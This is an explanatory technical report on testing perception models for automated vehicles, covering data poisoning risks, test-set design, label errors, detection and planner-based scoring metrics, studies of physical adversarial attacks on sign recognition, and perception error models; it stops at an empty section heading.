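In a data poisoning attack, someone alters part of the training data so that the model learns a hidden rule. The altered examples might pair a particular visual mark with a wrong label. A network trained on them can detect vehicles normally and still fail when the mark is present. If the mark never appears in the test recordings, the poisoned model can score as well as a clean one on AP, per-frame miss rates and the patterns of misses that ISCaP counts. If the attacker has also altered the data set aside for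 testing, the wrong labels there will make the model's failures look correct.

A company that records its own data and controls who can edit them has a reasonable defence, because an attacker would first need access to the data. That defence is weaker if the company uses public datasets, outside annotators or a network trained by another organisation. Building on such a network is common. RoboDistill's image network, for example, began as SAM.

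More test driving does little to close this gap. If a model has learned a shortcut by accident, the shortcut will cause errors at some rate in ordinary traffic, so enough driving will eventually expose it. With a poisoned model, the attacker chooses when and where the mark appears. The mark might never appear in traffic before the day of the attack, in which case the measured exposure would be zero, and multiplying it by a miss rate would give a crash rate of zero. A safety case therefore needs separate evidence about where the training data came from, who could change them and whether anyone did.

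## How can a perception model be tested on its own?

Testing a perception model alone requires choosing which scenes to test on, what to compare the output with, and how to score it. Hoss and colleagues organise their review around these three choices, and found that safety standards mostly leave them to the manufacturer. For example, the draft of UL 4600 that they reviewed requires evidence of how often the model misses objects or detects ones that are not there, but does not prescribe a test.

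### Choosing the test data

Test recordings must be separate from the training data, or the score will partly measure what the model has memorised. Splitting frames at random leaves near-copies of test frames in the training data. At ten frames per second, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second records a frame every metre, so a parked van in a test frame probably also appears in several training frames from almost the same angle. Assigning whole drives to either training or testing removes these near-copies. But a drive down the same street the next morning would still show many of the same parked cars, so engineers also need to split by place and date.

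How to split the data into training and test sets depends on what the test is meant to show. A company that will operate only in Hamburg can test on streets that appear in its training data, provided the test drives took place later than the training drives, but a company that plans to expand needs to test on cities absent from the training data.

A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Hoss and colleagues note that developers who evaluate on the same set many times may unintentionally optimise for it. If a team scores 20 equally good versions of a model and keeps the best, its score will be almost two standard errors too high on average. The safety case therefore needs recordings that nobody has used to choose between models.

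#### How much 10,000 frames can show

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 frames from 50 drives, with 200 frames per drive. Frames from the same drive share the weather, the light and often the same cars, so their errors are related. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors in two frames from the same drive, and m the number of frames per drive. Then n frames carry about as much information about the error rate as

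n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. If ρ is 0.1, the 10,000 frames are worth about 478. If ρ is 1, so that the model either succeeds or fails throughout each drive, they are worth 50.

For a measured miss rate of 5 per cent, with one car per frame, 10,000 independent frames would give a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points. With an effective number of 478 independent frames, the margin is about 2 points. Recording ten times as many frames on the same drives would raise the effective number only to 498, while spreading the original 10,000 frames over 100 drives would raise it to 917. The problem is worst for rare conditions. If it snowed on only two of the 50 drives, the set's 400 snowy frames show only two snowfalls.

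#### Finding the conditions that matter

Engineers divide the results by conditions such as light, weather, distance and type of object. Five conditions with four values each already produce 1,024 combinations. Combinatorial testing, which Hoss and colleagues say ISO 21448 suggests, requires only that every pair of values from different conditions occurs together in at least one test. In this example, 16 well-chosen combinations are enough. They would include a child at night and a child in the rain, but perhaps not a child on a rainy night. Hoss and colleagues also warn that a slight change in the weather can sharply change a network's output, so good results at two levels of rain do not guarantee a good result between them.

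Someone still has to decide which conditions to include. CV-HAZOP, the guide-word method that Salay and colleagues recommend, makes this choice more systematic. For instance, applying "less" to light suggests an underexposed image, and applying "as well as" to a pedestrian suggests a reflection in a shop window. Such methods rely on what experts know about sensors, but a network may have learned weaknesses that no expert would suspect. Hoss and colleagues point out that these could be more dangerous than the weaknesses experts expect. Engineers therefore also search large amounts of ordinary driving for failures they did not predict.

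It is hard to say when this search is complete. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as how fully a dataset includes all possible environmental conditions, behaviours and hazards in the ODD. Nobody can list all of those, so coverage can't be calculated as a percentage from this definition alone. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that listing every driving situation is impossible and proposes a probabilistic model of the ODD as a basis for testing. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work which found that common methods for choosing test parameters, including combinatorial testing, offer no systematic way to decide how much coverage is meaningful.

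*Towards Safer Cities* (2026) describes a more practical process, in which a company starts from the scenarios that a dataset should contain, looks for them in existing datasets and plans new recordings to fill the gaps. The company could do this without knowing what fraction of the ODD it had covered. The paper treats the sensor configuration as part of a dataset's description, because the sensors determine which parts of the surroundings the vehicle can perceive.

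#### Synthetic images

Synthetic images can fill some of the gaps. A simulator stores the position of every object it draws, so the reference data are exact. It can also show the same child crossing the same road at noon, at dusk and in fog. If the model detects the child at noon but not in an otherwise identical image with fog, engineers know the simulated fog caused the miss.

But synthetic images differ from camera images, which is another distribution shift. A model may miss the child because the texture of the child's coat is unrealistic, or detect the child because the simulated fog lacks the glare of real headlights. Radar is also difficult to simulate, and Hoss and colleagues mention its reflections from motorway guardrails as a separate research topic. If a model fails in simulation, engineers have good reason to record the same situation with real sensors. A low miss rate in simulation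 is weak evidence unless they have checked that the model makes similar errors on real recordings and on synthetic copies of them.

### Choosing what to compare with

Most driving datasets get their reference data from people who draw boxes on the recordings with the help of software. Unlike the model in the vehicle, this software works offline, so it can use later frames to label earlier ones. A distant car may return only a few lidar points at first, but the software can identify it once the vehicle gets closer and then label it in the earlier frames.

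Annotators can't label what the recordings don't show. If a van hides a child from every sensor on the vehicle, the labels will probably omit the child, so the test will not count a miss. Labels made from the vehicle's own data also provide no independent check of its sensors or where they are mounted. Hoss and colleagues describe several alternatives to such labels.

| Source of reference data | Advantage | Weakness |
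|---|---|---|
| Extra sensors on the test vehicle | Check the vehicle's normal sensors | Automated vehicles often already carry the best sensors available |
| Satellite positioning on other road users | Accurate to a few centimetres in the open | Covers only equipped road users, and buildings and trees disturb the signal |
| Cameras on drones | See behind parked vehicles | Treetops and bridges block the view |
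| Sensors on buildings and gantries | Can cover a large area | Cover only the places where someone has installed them |
| A majority vote among the vehicle's own sensor systems | Needs no extra equipment or human labels | Cannot reveal an object that most of the systems missed |

A company could use voting across a whole fleet, but voting is unreliable when sensors fail together. The camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues compared missed the same 5.2 per cent of objects within 10 metres, so comparing their outputs would not have revealed those misses.

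An outside source's clock must also match the vehicle's. If the two clocks differ by 0.05 seconds, a car travelling at 20 metres per second appears 1 metre from its true position. For a car 4.5 metres long, a shift of 1 metre along its length reduces the IoU to 3.5/5.5, or 0.64. That is below the usual threshold of 0.7, so the test would count a perfect detection as both a miss and a false alarm.

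#### How label errors change the score

Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 labelled pedestrians are really posters or statues. A model that correctly ignores them and misses 1 in 1,000 real pedestrians will appear to miss about 6 in 1,000. This test could not show that the model meets a limit of 2 in 1,000, even with unlimited data of the same quality.

Missing labels lower a detector's measured precision, because correct detections of unlabelled objects are counted as false alarms. Penquitt and colleagues found that KITTI's annotators had missed objects equal to 2.4 per cent of the number they labelled. A detector that found every object and made no errors would therefore have 24 false alarms counted against it for every 1,000 labelled objects, and its measured precision would be 97.7 per cent instead of 100.

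If annotators and the model overlook the same objects, the test will overstate the model's accuracy. Suppose a model misses 10 of 1,000 pedestrians, and the annotators also overlooked 6 of those 10 because they were standing in deep shadow. The measured miss rate will be 4 out of 994, or 0.4 per cent, instead of 1.0 per cent. Engineers can ask people to review every disagreement between the model and the labels, but this would not find the six pedestrians in shadow, who are missing from both. Drone footage or a second team of annotators might reveal them.

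### What the standard scores count

Suppose a test set contains four cars and four pedestrians. A detector finds all four cars without a false alarm. It also reports four pedestrians, one of which does not exist. The table lists the pedestrian reports from most to least confident, with the recall and precision from accepting each report and all those above it.

| Report | Real pedestrian? | Recall | Precision |
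|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 2/4 | 1 |
| 3 | No | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | Yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |

At each level of recall, the usual calculation takes the best precision at that level or any higher one. Here, that precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75. Beyond that it is 0, because the detector never finds the fourth pedestrian. The AP for pedestrians is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, list several versions of this calculation. One version for KITTI averages the precision at 11 evenly spaced levels of recall and would give 0.68 here.

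The AP for cars is 1, so the mean over the two classes, called mean average precision (mAP), is 0.84. Suppose the missed pedestrian was 10 metres ahead and about to step into the road. A second detector finds every pedestrian but misses a parked car 80 metres away. Its car reports follow the pattern in the table, so its mAP is also 0.84.

If the classes contained different numbers of objects, the two misses would lower the mAP by different amounts, but the difference would not depend on how dangerous each miss was. In a test with 1,000 cars and 50 pedestrians, missing one pedestrian lowers the mAP about 20 times as much as missing one car. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also criticises AP for neglecting the type and speed of objects. It introduces a dataset that labels how critical each object is to perceive,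 taking the object's movement into account.

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) includes more information about each detection. It is the average of the mAP and a second number that measures how accurately the detector describes the objects it has found:

NDS = ½ [mAP + ⅕ Σ (1 − min(1, e))].

The sum covers five average errors e, in position, size, heading, velocity and attributes such as whether a car is parked. With a mAP of 0.60 and errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15, the second number is 0.72 and the NDS is 0.66. Because the formula caps each error at 1, an average velocity error of 15 metres per second lowers the score by the same amount as an error of 1 metre per second.

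NDS also depends little on where a miss occurs. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, removed five vehicles from the object list of each scene. NDS was roughly the same whether the missing vehicles were distant or near.

Tracking scores can also hide a dangerous miss. One common measure counts an object as mostly tracked if the tracker follows it for more than 80 per cent of the time it is present. A stopped car would count as mostly tracked if the tracker followed it for 8.5 seconds and lost it for the last 1.5. A vehicle approaching it at 20 metres per second would cover the final 30 metres without the car on its object list.

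If the planner uses confidence scores, engineers must test those too. They can group detections by confidence and check what share of each group is correct. Hoss and colleagues give the example of a detector that reports 80 to 90 per cent confidence for objects that exist only 70 per cent of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by the number of detections in each. A detector may have a low calibration error by day and still be overconfident in fog, so engineers also need to calculate the error separately for each condition.

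### Scores that allow for danger

One way to account for danger is to count only errors within the distance that the vehicle needs to stop safely. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' 2017 paper, provides such a distance. For a vehicle at speed v behind another at speed u, a simplified version is

vt + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

where t is the reaction time, b is the deceleration that the vehicle behind can achieve, and B is the hardest braking of the vehicle in front. (The full formula also allows for acceleration during the reaction time.) If t is 0.5 seconds and b is 4 metres per second squared, a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second must see a stopped car from at least 60 metres away. At 10 metres per second, 17.5 metres is enough. Missing a stopped car 40 metres ahead would therefore count as dangerous at the higher speed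 but not at the lower one. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), which describes a metric first presented in 2020, uses an RSS distance in this way and also takes into account how long detection takes.

Engineers can also apply the RSS rules to both object lists and compare the results. An error is a safety-critical miss if only the true situation is dangerous, and a safety-critical ghost if only the perceived one is. A wrong velocity can therefore count as a miss even if the box is in the right place. Hoss and colleagues describe another method, by Salay and two co-authors, which compares the worst harm that the vehicle's resulting actions could cause. Under this method, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist adds no potential harm if the planner treats both alike, but it does if the planner is less cautious around cyclists.

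Gamerdinger and colleagues use gradual weights instead of a fixed boundary. The weight of a missed object is its criticality multiplied by the likely severity of a collision. Criticality depends partly on the time to collision, and falls as that time increases, from 0.99 at 1 second to 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds. Severity comes from injury models fitted to real crashes. The largest weight counts 16 times and the second largest 4 times, so that many harmless results don't hide one dangerous miss.

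In one of the simulated accidents used to test the score, the detector missed a car approaching an intersection from the left. Over 28 frames, the safety score for objects fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the car came closer, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. A statistical model generated the detection errors, so the experiment illustrates the score but does not show how safe any real detector is. The factors of 16 and 4 are design choices, and different factors could change which of two detectors scores better.

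#### Boxes that are too far away

The direction of a position error matters as well. If a detector places a car 1 metre too far ahead, the vehicle may brake too late, while placing the car 1 metre too close usually makes the vehicle more cautious. For a car 4.5 metres long, the IoU is 0.64 in both cases.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures that distinguish these errors. The first, Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC), multiplies the share of the object that the predicted box covers, as seen from the vehicle, by a factor that falls below 1 if the box is too far away. For a car directly ahead whose rear is 20 metres away, a box of the correct size scores about 0.86 if it is 1 metre too far away and 1 if it is 1 metre too close. The second, EC-IoU, is a version of IoU that gives more weight to the parts of the object nearest the vehicle.

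The choice of measure can change a test's conclusion. Liao and colleagues scored lidar detectors at an intersection near Munich, with and without data from a roadside lidar. With ordinary IoU, the roadside data raised the mAP for objects visible from the vehicle from 57.0 to 67.5 per cent. With EC-IoU, the mAP rose only from 55.1 to 55.8 per cent. The roadside data reduced false alarms but tended to shift boxes slightly away from the vehicle.

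USC has the opposite weakness. It gives a perfect score to a box that is much too large or too close, even though such a box might make a planner brake hard. It also applies only to boxes that match a real object, so Liao and colleagues average it with NDS to account for missed objects and false detections.

#### Errors that last

Most of these scores measure one frame at a time. ISCaP's risk-aware metric instead counts sequences of misses that could cause a crash and weights them by how often the vehicle encounters the situation. In the earlier PointPillars example, such a sequence had at least 14 missed frames out of 55.

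Suppose two detectors each process 100 approaches to a stopped car. The first misses five scattered frames in every approach, or 9 per cent of all frames. The second misses 20 frames in a row in two approaches and none in the others, or 0.7 per cent of all frames. The second detector has a much lower miss rate per frame, but only its misses form hazardous sequences.

False alarms can persist too. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* describes a nuScenes case in which a tracker reported a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. A frame-by-frame score counts this as 39 false alarms, the same as 39 brief ones scattered around the edges of other scenes.

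### Scoring perception through a planner

Philion and colleagues use a planner to decide which errors matter, so they don't have to choose a weight for each kind. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. From a map and a list of objects, the network predicts where a vehicle will be over the next few seconds. Its output is a probability for each cell of a grid, with cells 0.3 metres wide. To score a detector, they run this planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. The planning KL-divergence (PKL) for each future moment is

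Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)),

where p(x) is the probability that the vehicle will be in cell x given the true objects, and q(x) is the probability given the detected ones. Adding the results for all the future moments gives the PKL of the scene, which is 0 if the detected objects match the true ones.

For simplicity, suppose there are only two cells, one before a stopped car and one beyond it. With the true object list, the planner gives a probability of 0.9 to stopping in time and 0.1 to driving on. If the perception model misses the stopped car and these probabilities swap, the PKL is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or 1.76. If it instead misses a car parked at the roadside and the probabilities change only to 0.88 and 0.12, the PKL is 0.002.

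Among the scenes with real detections, the one with the worst PKL contained a false detection directly ahead, which made a truck seem to be moving backwards. One of the scenes with the best PKL contained several false detections of pedestrians, but the vehicle was waiting at a traffic light and they made no difference to its plan.

#### What people considered dangerous

To compare PKL with human judgement, Philion and colleagues showed online workers pairs of short animations. Each pair showed the same scene with two different sets of artificial detection errors, and the workers chose the more dangerous set. In 730 responses covering 75 scenes, the workers agreed with PKL 79 per cent of the time and with NDS 21 per cent.

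The team deliberately chose cases in which PKL and NDS disagreed, so the 79 per cent does not measure how often PKL is right in ordinary scenes, where the two scores may agree. The 730 responses are also not independent, because each scene received about ten. Some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task, for instance by thinking the vehicle had hit something. The study is reasonable evidence that PKL matches people's intuition better than NDS does when the two conflict, but nobody checked whether the errors people chose would have caused more crashes.

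#### When the plan hardly changes

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that the change in a vehicle's plan is a poor measure of the harm a perception error does. If a detector reports a traffic cone that isn't there, the vehicle may make a long but harmless detour. If it misplaces a real cone slightly, the vehicle may make a small detour and hit it. The plan changes more in the first case, but the second is worse. An error may also leave the plan unchanged while greatly narrowing the margin between the planner's options. For example, a vehicle might continue straight between two falsely detected cones when slightly different positions would have made it brake.

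Li and Yang's alternative, TIP, uses the scores a planner gives its candidate paths. It measures how much a perception error reduces the correct path's lead over any other candidate. Suppose the planner, given the true objects, scores continuing at 10 and braking at 4, a lead of 6. If the invented cones reduce the score for continuing to 5, its lead falls to 1. The vehicle still continues, but TIP records a loss of 5.

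PKL can reflect part of such a change because it compares probabilities for every position, not just the chosen path. But Li and Yang found many real scenes in which PKL was close to 0 and TIP was not. In one, a false alarm changed the vehicle's path only mildly but caused a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of −76.4 metres per second cubed, whereas the typical limit is about 1 in either direction.

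They also compared the scores with the judgement of ten human drivers, using 258 pairs of scenarios with real perception errors. Where TIP and PKL disagreed about which error was worse, the drivers agreed with TIP 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent against NDS. The margin over PKL is modest, and TIP used the developers' own planner, which they had tested extensively on the road.

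Another of their examples shows why the way a planner rates outcomes also needs scrutiny. A vehicle moving at 14 metres per second brakes at up to 4 metres per second squared and needs about 30 metres to stop. TIP rates missing an obstacle at 30 metres as worse than missing one at 20, because the vehicle would hit the one at 20 metres even if it detected it. But with the same reaction time, detecting that obstacle would reduce the impact speed from 14 metres per second to about 9, which could make a large difference to the people involved. A planner that penalises every collision equally would not account for this.

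The choice of score can influence which model a company releases. When Li and Yang trained a detector for 15 rounds, its NDS tended to rise throughout, but PKL and TIP hardly improved after the seventh. PKL and TIP also depend on the planner used to compute them, and Li and Yang advise comparing only results from the same planner. If a company changes how hard its vehicles can brake, the errors that matter will change, and engineers will have to score every perception model again on the same recordings.

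## Do perception scores predict how the vehicle drives?

The studies of PKL and TIP relied on people's judgement of which errors were dangerous. A more direct check is to run several perception models in the same vehicle over the same routes and see whether it crashes less with the models that have better scores. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) did this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, for *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*.

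### Sixteen detectors and one planner

The team trained eight lidar detector designs on data from CARLA and kept two versions of each, one after 36 hours of training and one after 72. The rest of the vehicle's software was the same for all 16 detectors. A tracker estimated each object's speed and passed on only objects it had followed for four frames in a row. A neural network called PlanT then planned the path. With each detector, the vehicle drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km through dense traffic in six simulated towns.

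The team counted collisions and recorded CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each collision or traffic violation. If the penalty for hitting another vehicle is 0.6, a vehicle that finishes the route after one such collision gets the same score as one that stops safely 60 per cent of the way along.

The table gives the absolute correlation of each perception score with the two outcomes across the 16 detectors, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The ranges in brackets are approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated here from the published correlations. Path displacement is the distance between the paths PlanT plans from the true objects and from the detected objects.

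| Perception score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score (NDS) | 0.852 (0.62–0.95) | 0.907 (0.75–0.97) |
| Average precision (AP) | 0.805 (0.51–0.93) | 0.903 (0.74–0.97) |
| Path displacement, average | 0.784 (0.47–0.92) | 0.770 (0.44–0.92) |
| AP weighted by accuracy of heading | 0.742 (0.39–0.90) | 0.894 (0.72–0.96) |
| Path displacement, final point | 0.703 (0.32–0.89) | 0.653 (0.23–0.87) |

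All five scores therefore help predict how the vehicle drives in this simulator. Calculating the perception scores took about four minutes, while driving the 36 routes with one detector took three days on a single graphics card.

Giving nearby objects more weight in AP raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues suggest that many collisions happen when perception misses something directly in front of the vehicle. They add that the weighting favours defensive vehicles, which complete less of the route.

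The scores based on a planner predicted collisions less well than AP did. This is surprising given the arguments for PKL and TIP, although the team tested neither. Path displacement measures only how far the plan moves, so Li and Yang's objection that a large change of plan can be harmless applies to it. Philion and colleagues also found that NDS and PKL rose and fell together when they added random errors to every object in a dataset. A poorly trained detector probably makes more errors of every kind, so many scores will rank it below a good one. PKL's advantage should appear when two detectors make similar numbers of errors in different places, and this experiment wasn't designed to isolate such cases.

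### What sixteen points can support

The ranking of the scores is much less certain than the finding that they all correlate with driving. Because every score describes the same 16 detectors, comparing two scores properly requires the correlation between them, not just a check of whether their intervals overlap. If that correlation were 0.95 for NDS and AP, the gap between 0.852 and 0.805 would have a p-value of about 0.3, so a gap that large would often arise by chance even if both scores predicted driving equally well. For collisions, 0.907 and 0.903 are practically the same.

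Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the 16 detectors are two versions each of eight designs. If the two versions of each design behave alike, the effective sample size is closer to eight, and the interval for the correlation between NDS and the driving score widens to 0.37–0.97.

Including half-trained detectors may also have raised the correlations, because a wider range of quality tends to produce a higher correlation. A company choosing its next release will usually compare detectors that are all fairly good. If the relationship is linear with constant scatter, and the NDS of those candidates varies only a third as much, the correlation of 0.852 would fall to about 0.48. Schreier and colleagues recommend the scores for rougher comparisons and quick tests of ideas.

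A correlation also doesn't supply the crash rate that a safety case needs.

### One simulator and one set of drives

The detectors learned from CARLA data and the vehicle drove in CARLA, so the experiment doesn't show whether the relationship holds under a distribution shift, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. A large fall in AP may do little harm, as with PointRCNN's wrongly sized boxes, so a line fitted to the CARLA results could predict far too many crashes. It could also predict too few, because the CARLA vehicle ignored detections with a confidence below 0.3, and AP does not depend on a confidence threshold.

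The team also calculated the perception scores from logs of the same drives that produced the collisions. Each detector's score therefore included the situations its own errors had led to. Recordings of human driving leave out most of these situations, so scores calculated from them might predict collisions less well.

The planner received the vehicle's lane and the state of traffic lights directly from the simulator, so errors in perceiving these could not affect the results. Schreier and colleagues also caution that they used only one planner, and that other planners may rely on different information about the objects.

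### Networks that steer

Earlier studies of networks that steer directly from camera images were less encouraging. An open-loop test of such a network measures how far its steering angle for each recorded image is from a reference angle, usually the human driver's. *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) reports a 2018 finding by Codevilla and colleagues that this steering error did not correlate with driving quality in CARLA, so two networks with similar errors could drive very differently.

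Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared open-loop and closed-loop tests of three steering networks in more than 700 simulated scenarios. Large open-loop errors always led to safety violations in the closed-loop test, but many violations also occurred where the open-loop error was small. The team then looked for conditions in which the two tests would agree, so that engineers could skip some simulations. They found none that predicted agreement with a probability above 71 per cent.

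Their explanation is that small errors accumulate. If the front wheels of a car with 2.7 metres between its axles always point 1 degree too far to the left on a straight road, the car will be 1.5 metres off course after about 21 metres. In an open-loop test, the error stays at 1 degree, because a human was driving and the next image still comes from the middle of the lane. That error would have been within the 2.5-degree limit in the first version of the study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

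Stocco and colleagues repeated that first version and traced much of the disagreement to how it measured the open-loop error. The original team averaged the error over a whole scenario, so a network that is wrong by 0.5 degrees for 27 seconds, then by 12.5 degrees for the last three seconds before it leaves the road, passes with an average error of 1.7 degrees. The original team had also taken the correct steering angles from an autopilot that followed a different path and so often saw different images than the network did.

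The replication instead used the three seconds before each failure and took the correct angle from the most similar labelled image. The team tested two networks in a simulator, with 18 failed drives and 18 normal ones for each. Averaging over the whole drive missed 20 of the 36 failures, while the new method missed two. On a small radio-controlled car, the new method agreed with the driving outcome in 83 per cent of cases for one network. For the other, the figure is 86 per cent in the text but 81 per cent when calculated from the counts in the results table.

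Large steering errors usually came just before the failures, but an open-loop test might not have found them in advance, because the researchers knew which three seconds to examine only after the network had driven off the road. This study and the CARLA study of detectors also both found close agreement when they scored a model on situations that its own driving had produced.

More than one steering angle can also be right. The open-loop test wrongly predicted failure in 9 of the 36 normal drives of the radio-controlled car. In one bend, the human turned the wheels by about 10 degrees and the network by about 16, and the car stayed on the track both times. This problem is smaller for perception, as Mobileye argues, so the steering results may understate how well open-loop tests of perception predict driving.

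### Networks that plan a path

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected other researchers' published results for driving systems tested both on recordings and in CARLA. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path hardly predicted the driving score. The reported rank correlation is −0.36, but the figures in the paper's table give −0.14. With so few systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

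The overall score from a newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, predicted the driving score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. NAVSIM scores four seconds of the planned path on measures including collisions, departures from the road and progress. One of the eight systems, SafeDrive, had the best results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road and ranked third overall on NAVSIM, but came fifth in CARLA. The team attributes this to slow driving, which CARLA penalises. Progress along the route predicted the driving score better than collision avoidance did (0.83 against 0.45).

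Four seconds is too short for some problems to develop. A vehicle that drives slightly too slowly loses little on NAVSIM, but on a longer route it may miss a green light and eventually run out of time. The other cars also follow their recorded paths even if the vehicle cuts in front of them, whereas in a closed-loop test they might brake or swerve.

*iPad* (2025), a paper on a network that drives from sensor data, compared 20 versions of the network saved during training. Versions with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in the simulator. The paper suggests this could be because the simulated traffic reacts to the vehicle, while the open-loop scores are based on recorded traffic.

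Most of these systems combine perception and planning, so the results don't isolate perception. The results are also noisy, since the same system's driving score can vary by about five points between runs. Recorded images can support a comparison of perception outputs, but a claim about closed-loop driving also needs evidence of how the vehicle's commands and motion affect what its sensors capture next. The results support this limit, as does the review *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026).

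### Attacks that fool the detector but not the vehicle

Research on physical attacks offers another way to compare component results with how the vehicle drives, because the attacks cause perception errors on purpose. An attacker alters a real object, such as a stop sign, so that a detector misses it. Most studies report the share of video frames in which the attack succeeds.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed stop signs on a real road at distances from 45 metres to 4. They measured how often four detectors found the altered signs, then reproduced those detection rates in a simulated vehicle with a tracker, a planner and a controller. Against the detectors alone, the attacks succeeded in 5 to 71 per cent of cases across five combinations of attack and detector. But the simulated vehicle never ran the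 stop sign in ten runs at each tested speed, from 25 to 35 mph.

The attacks worked mostly at long range. By the time the vehicle had to brake, the detector had found the sign often enough for the tracker to hold on to it. At 30 mph, for example, the vehicle needed about 15 metres to stop, and one detector still found the altered sign in 90 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres away.

The highest success rate, 71 per cent, also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average of the miss rates over nine distance ranges, and that detector could not detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for the unaltered sign was 66 per cent, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

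In the same study, however, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average when the researchers designed attacks with the whole vehicle in mind. Even without such a redesign, an existing attack on pedestrian detection caused a collision in 7 per cent of runs at 25 mph, 53 per cent at 30 mph and 80 per cent at 35 mph, averaged over three detectors.

The outcome also depended on the vehicle's tracker settings and braking, which a perception test leaves out. In a further test at 35 mph, with the vehicle braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, the original stop-sign attack caused violations in 20 per cent of runs under one tracker setting and 50 per cent under another. With braking at 6 metres per second squared, it caused none under either setting.

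#### Commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks that hide stop signs or speed limit signs on four car models from popular brands in the United States. They ran 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, three times each. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did, an overall success rate of 6.7 per cent. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent on detectors that weren't used to design the attacks.

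The team's main explanation is that many cars store the signs they detect. Three of the four models still registered a sign after it had been hidden for 60 seconds, and cleared it only after driving past its location. An attack that hides a sign in half of all frames will therefore usually fail, because the car needs to detect the sign only briefly. An attack that makes a false sign appear, by contrast, may need only one brief success.

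Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed, because the fourth model didn't keep signs in memory and all the attacks on it failed too. Both successful combinations were against stop-sign recognition in a car that did keep signs in memory.

The conditions may also have favoured the cars. They drove at 5 mph in a rooftop car park in sunshine, and at that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 35 mph it would take about three seconds and have far fewer chances to detect the sign. Three runs are too few to rule out an attack that works fairly often. An attack that succeeds half the time would still have a one in eight chance of failing in all three.

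An earlier study, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that the rest of the vehicle will compensate for a weak detector. A low success rate for old attacks is also poor evidence about new ones, because an attacker, unlike snow, can adapt to a vehicle's tracker and brakes.

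## How can a planner be tested against perception errors before the two are joined?

In simulation, a planner normally receives a perfect list of the objects around the vehicle. Engineers can make the test harder by removing, moving or inventing objects in this list. For the result to apply to the road, these errors must resemble those of the real perception model in kind, frequency and duration. A perception error model (PEM) is a statistical stand-in for perception that adds such errors to the true scene. Hawasly and colleagues adopted PEMs at the driving-software company Five because simulating light and sensor physics in detail would have been very costly at the scale they needed.

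### Fitting the errors

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write W for the true list of surrounding objects and E for the error that perception makes. The error model is then

PEM(W) ≈ W + E,

and the planner responds to W + E instead of W. The plus sign is shorthand, because an error can also delete an object.

To fit their model, the team replayed 1,000 nuScenes recordings, each 20 seconds long, through the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system from Baidu. They saved its object lists alongside the nuScenes labels, then paired each labelled object with a reported one up to 10 metres away. This limit affects the rest of the analysis because it determines which objects count as missed. A car reported 9 metres out of place counts as detected with a large position error, but would count as missed if the limit were 2 metres.

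Next, they divided the data by the object's position and by how much of it was visible. For position, they used a grid around the vehicle, with sectors of 30 degrees and rings 10 metres deep. For visibility, they used four levels. Out to 100 metres, that makes 480 combinations. For each one, they estimated seven numbers. Two describe whether perception detects the object, and five describe the position error (its average and spread in distance and in angle, and the correlation between the two). Some combinations have few or no recorded objects, so the team used a statistical method that pulls each estimate towards those of its neighbours. A combination with no data takes the average of its neighbours' estimates.

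In the simulator, the error model looks up the combination for each true object, randomly determines whether perception detects it and, if so, draws a position error. The planner receives the resulting list of objects. In *CoPEM* (2022), the same team also added delay by applying the model to the scene as it was a moment earlier. At 10 metres per second, a delay of 0.5 seconds leaves the planner 5 metres less room to brake.

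### Misses that persist

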